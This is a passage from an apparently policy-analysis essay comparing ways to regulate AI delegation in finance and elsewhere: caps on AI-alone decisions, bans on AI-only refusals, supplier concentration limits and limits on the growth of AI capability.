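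The lender could also send the 80,000 loans to a subsidiary in a country with no cap, and its reported figures would be the same as if it had outsourced them. To prevent this, the regulator could count decisions by where the borrower lives rather than where the software runs, and make access to the subsidiary's records a condition of the lender's licence. This is feasible for loans because the lender needs legal permission to operate in the borrower's country, but it would be harder for the platform, which could serve its users from almost anywhere.

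A rule based on the borrower's location still leaves the lender free to hire reviewers abroad. If they earned $8 an hour, 6,667 hours of careful review would cost about $53,000 instead of $267,000. Checking review times and planting errors would not reveal a problem, because people would be making the decisions. But those people would not be in the borrowers' country, so that country would still depend on others to take the work back.

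Business can also move abroad without any evasion, because a foreign lender not subject to the cap may attract customers with cheaper loans. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to weaken limits adopted by one country alone, and better data wouldn't stop it.

### What financial authorities do now

Financial authorities have not set a cap on AI delegation. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board consulted on twelve "sound practices" for firms that adopt AI, covering areas such as data, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. For AI agents, the consultation discusses giving each one its own identifier, listing the actions it may not take, requiring two approvals for financial transactions, and having a way to shut it down. Firms can adapt the practices to their circumstances, and none of the practices limits how much a firm may delegate.

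Certavixx Technologies supports the practices but objects that they apply to "AI use cases", which each firm will define differently. One bank might count a loan-approval system as a single use case, while another counts the document reader, the scoring model and the payment agent separately. A supervisor could not compare the two banks even if both followed all twelve practices. The company proposes a common unit, the "delegated decision-and-action system", which includes the model, its instructions, memory, tools, permissions and data, and the points where people decide.

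That would helpfully settle what to count as one system, but not how much each system adds to a firm's exposure. A bank with three such systems might have delegated far more than a bank with thirty. Certavixx Technologies proposes sorting systems into four tiers, from assistants that only draft text to agents that take consequential actions on their own. Like other autonomy levels, these tiers can't be added up, though a regulator could restrict the top one. In its working paper, the company warns against reducing complex risk to a superficial score.

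In April 2026, by contrast, US regulators revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models and excluded generative and agentic AI, calling these systems novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must still control them under their general risk management. Bodkin and colleagues see the exclusion as a sign that even the most mature discipline for checking models has left out the systems that now matter most.

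The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board proposes measures closer to those of bank regulation. Cecchetti and colleagues rank features of AI that could make financial crises worse, putting the difficulty of monitoring AI first, followed by the small number of suppliers and the similarity of their models. Among other measures, they propose recalibrating banks' capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a panic, and labelling financial products that use AI. They also want AI suppliers and users to bear some of the losses (to have "skin in the game").

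Adjusting capital requirements avoids the need for an AI equivalent of capital, because the bank's ordinary capital would absorb the losses. But if a supervisor wanted 1% more capital from banks that rely heavily on AI, it would have to define "heavily", so it would still need a way to measure that reliance. A bank's capital also doesn't help a refused applicant or a dismissed loan officer.

The European Central Bank is still working on the data on AI use. Its November *Financial Stability Review* (ECB, 2026) warns that relying heavily on a few outside suppliers increases operational risk. A special feature in the same issue, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), draws on surveys that are not directly comparable because they use different definitions, populations and questions. According to EconoTimes, the feature calls for better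 data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical suppliers and changes to market safeguards.

Even for one AI product, whether a cap has been breached can depend on how automation is defined. EconoTimes reports that automation rose from 27% of interactions on Claude.ai in January 2025 to 39% in August, but Anthropic's own figure for August was 49%. The lower figures appear to count only "directive" conversations. A supervisor with a 45% limit would have found a breach in August using Anthropic's figure, but not using the one EconoTimes reports.

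### Banning one kind of AI-alone decision

Banning AI from making one kind of decision alone avoids most of these difficulties. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. A single refusal made without one breaches the law, so the regulator doesn't need to compare a refused operation with a refused loan or count the insurer's other decisions.

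The law restricts refusals but leaves insurers free to use AI for approvals. Suppose a similar rule applied to the invented lender. If half of its 140,000 AI-alone decisions are refusals, officers would have to decide 70,000 more loans, and the AI-alone share would fall to 35%, below the 50% cap. At ten minutes each, these decisions would take about 11,700 hours and cost $467,000 a year.

The ban would also make better use of the officers' time, because they would examine the cases in which somebody stands to lose a loan. Under the general cap, the lender chooses which 40,000 loan decisions to give back to people, and it would save money by picking the easiest ones. Staff could still click "refuse" in 20 seconds under the ban, so the regulator would need the same review times and planted errors as before.

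A ban also covers only the decisions it lists. The lender could obey it and still let AI set credit limits, run debt collection and take over the approvals that officers still make. Kulveit and colleagues worry about many such steps adding up, and a regulator would need a very long list of bans to stop them.

### Limiting dependence on one supplier

Mendonca and Baily would adapt the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The largest banks now have to hold enough equity and long-term debt to fail without a bailout. AI suppliers have no direct equivalent to this buffer, so Mendonca and Baily propose resilience requirements instead. An important supplier would have to show that it has redundant systems, that it can switch to them when something fails, and that customers could replace it in practice. Regulators would also run stress tests for events such as the failure of a major cloud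 company, and financial firms would have to show that they could absorb the shock.

Mendonca and Baily would limit how far a financial firm may rely on any one AI supplier, much as regulators stop a bank from lending too much to one borrower. The Basel limit for most borrowers is 25% of the bank's core capital. They don't suggest a figure for AI, but they cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the business market for language models. If the same limit applied, so that no customer could buy more than 25% of its AI from one company, those three could have at most 75% of the market, and other suppliers' share would have to rise from about 12% to at least 25%.

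The regulator would still have to choose what the 25% is a percentage of. For a single lender, it could use loan decisions, which are similar enough to count equally. A bank that uses AI for lending, fraud checks and customer service would need a separate limit for each. Otherwise, it could give all its lending to one supplier and stay under the limit by sending millions of trivial customer messages to others. The limit would protect better against one supplier's outage than against a shared error, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

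Supplier limits and resilience tests address sudden failures, and in finance they may be more urgent than a cap on delegation, but they do little about gradual disempowerment. A lender with four AI suppliers, tested backups and no loan officers could pass every requirement that Mendonca and Baily propose. To catch such a lender, the regulator could add a stress test in which all AI is unavailable and people must keep the business running.

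### Limiting the growth of AI itself

A draft US law would apply to AI developers instead of the firms that use their systems. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require leading developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

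These powers can be used without a common unit for hospitals and lenders, and they apply to a handful of companies. The bill would let the government enforce them through civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stricter rules. Two other bills in Congress would also let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call this one the first to address the pace of development directly.

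Somebody would still have to choose the permitted rate of growth and a way to measure capability. A limit on inputs such as compute would be easier to check, but it would loosen as developers learned to do more with the same inputs. Another weakness is that most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. At the growth rate Epoch AI found for chip sales, the computing power sold each quarter would roughly quadruple in those 18 months.

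Slower growth in capability would give regulators and employers more time to adapt, but it wouldn't limit delegation to the AI that already exists. The invented lender's scoring program is small and simple, and no limit on new models would affect its 140,000 AI-alone loans. A general cap could cover that lender and every other user of old technology, including uses nobody had thought to ban. But it would need an agreed exchange rate between loans, treatments and deleted posts, and a regulator able to inspect all of them. A country could ban AI-alone refusals, set a supplier limit for banks and create a power over AI developers without settling that exchange rate.
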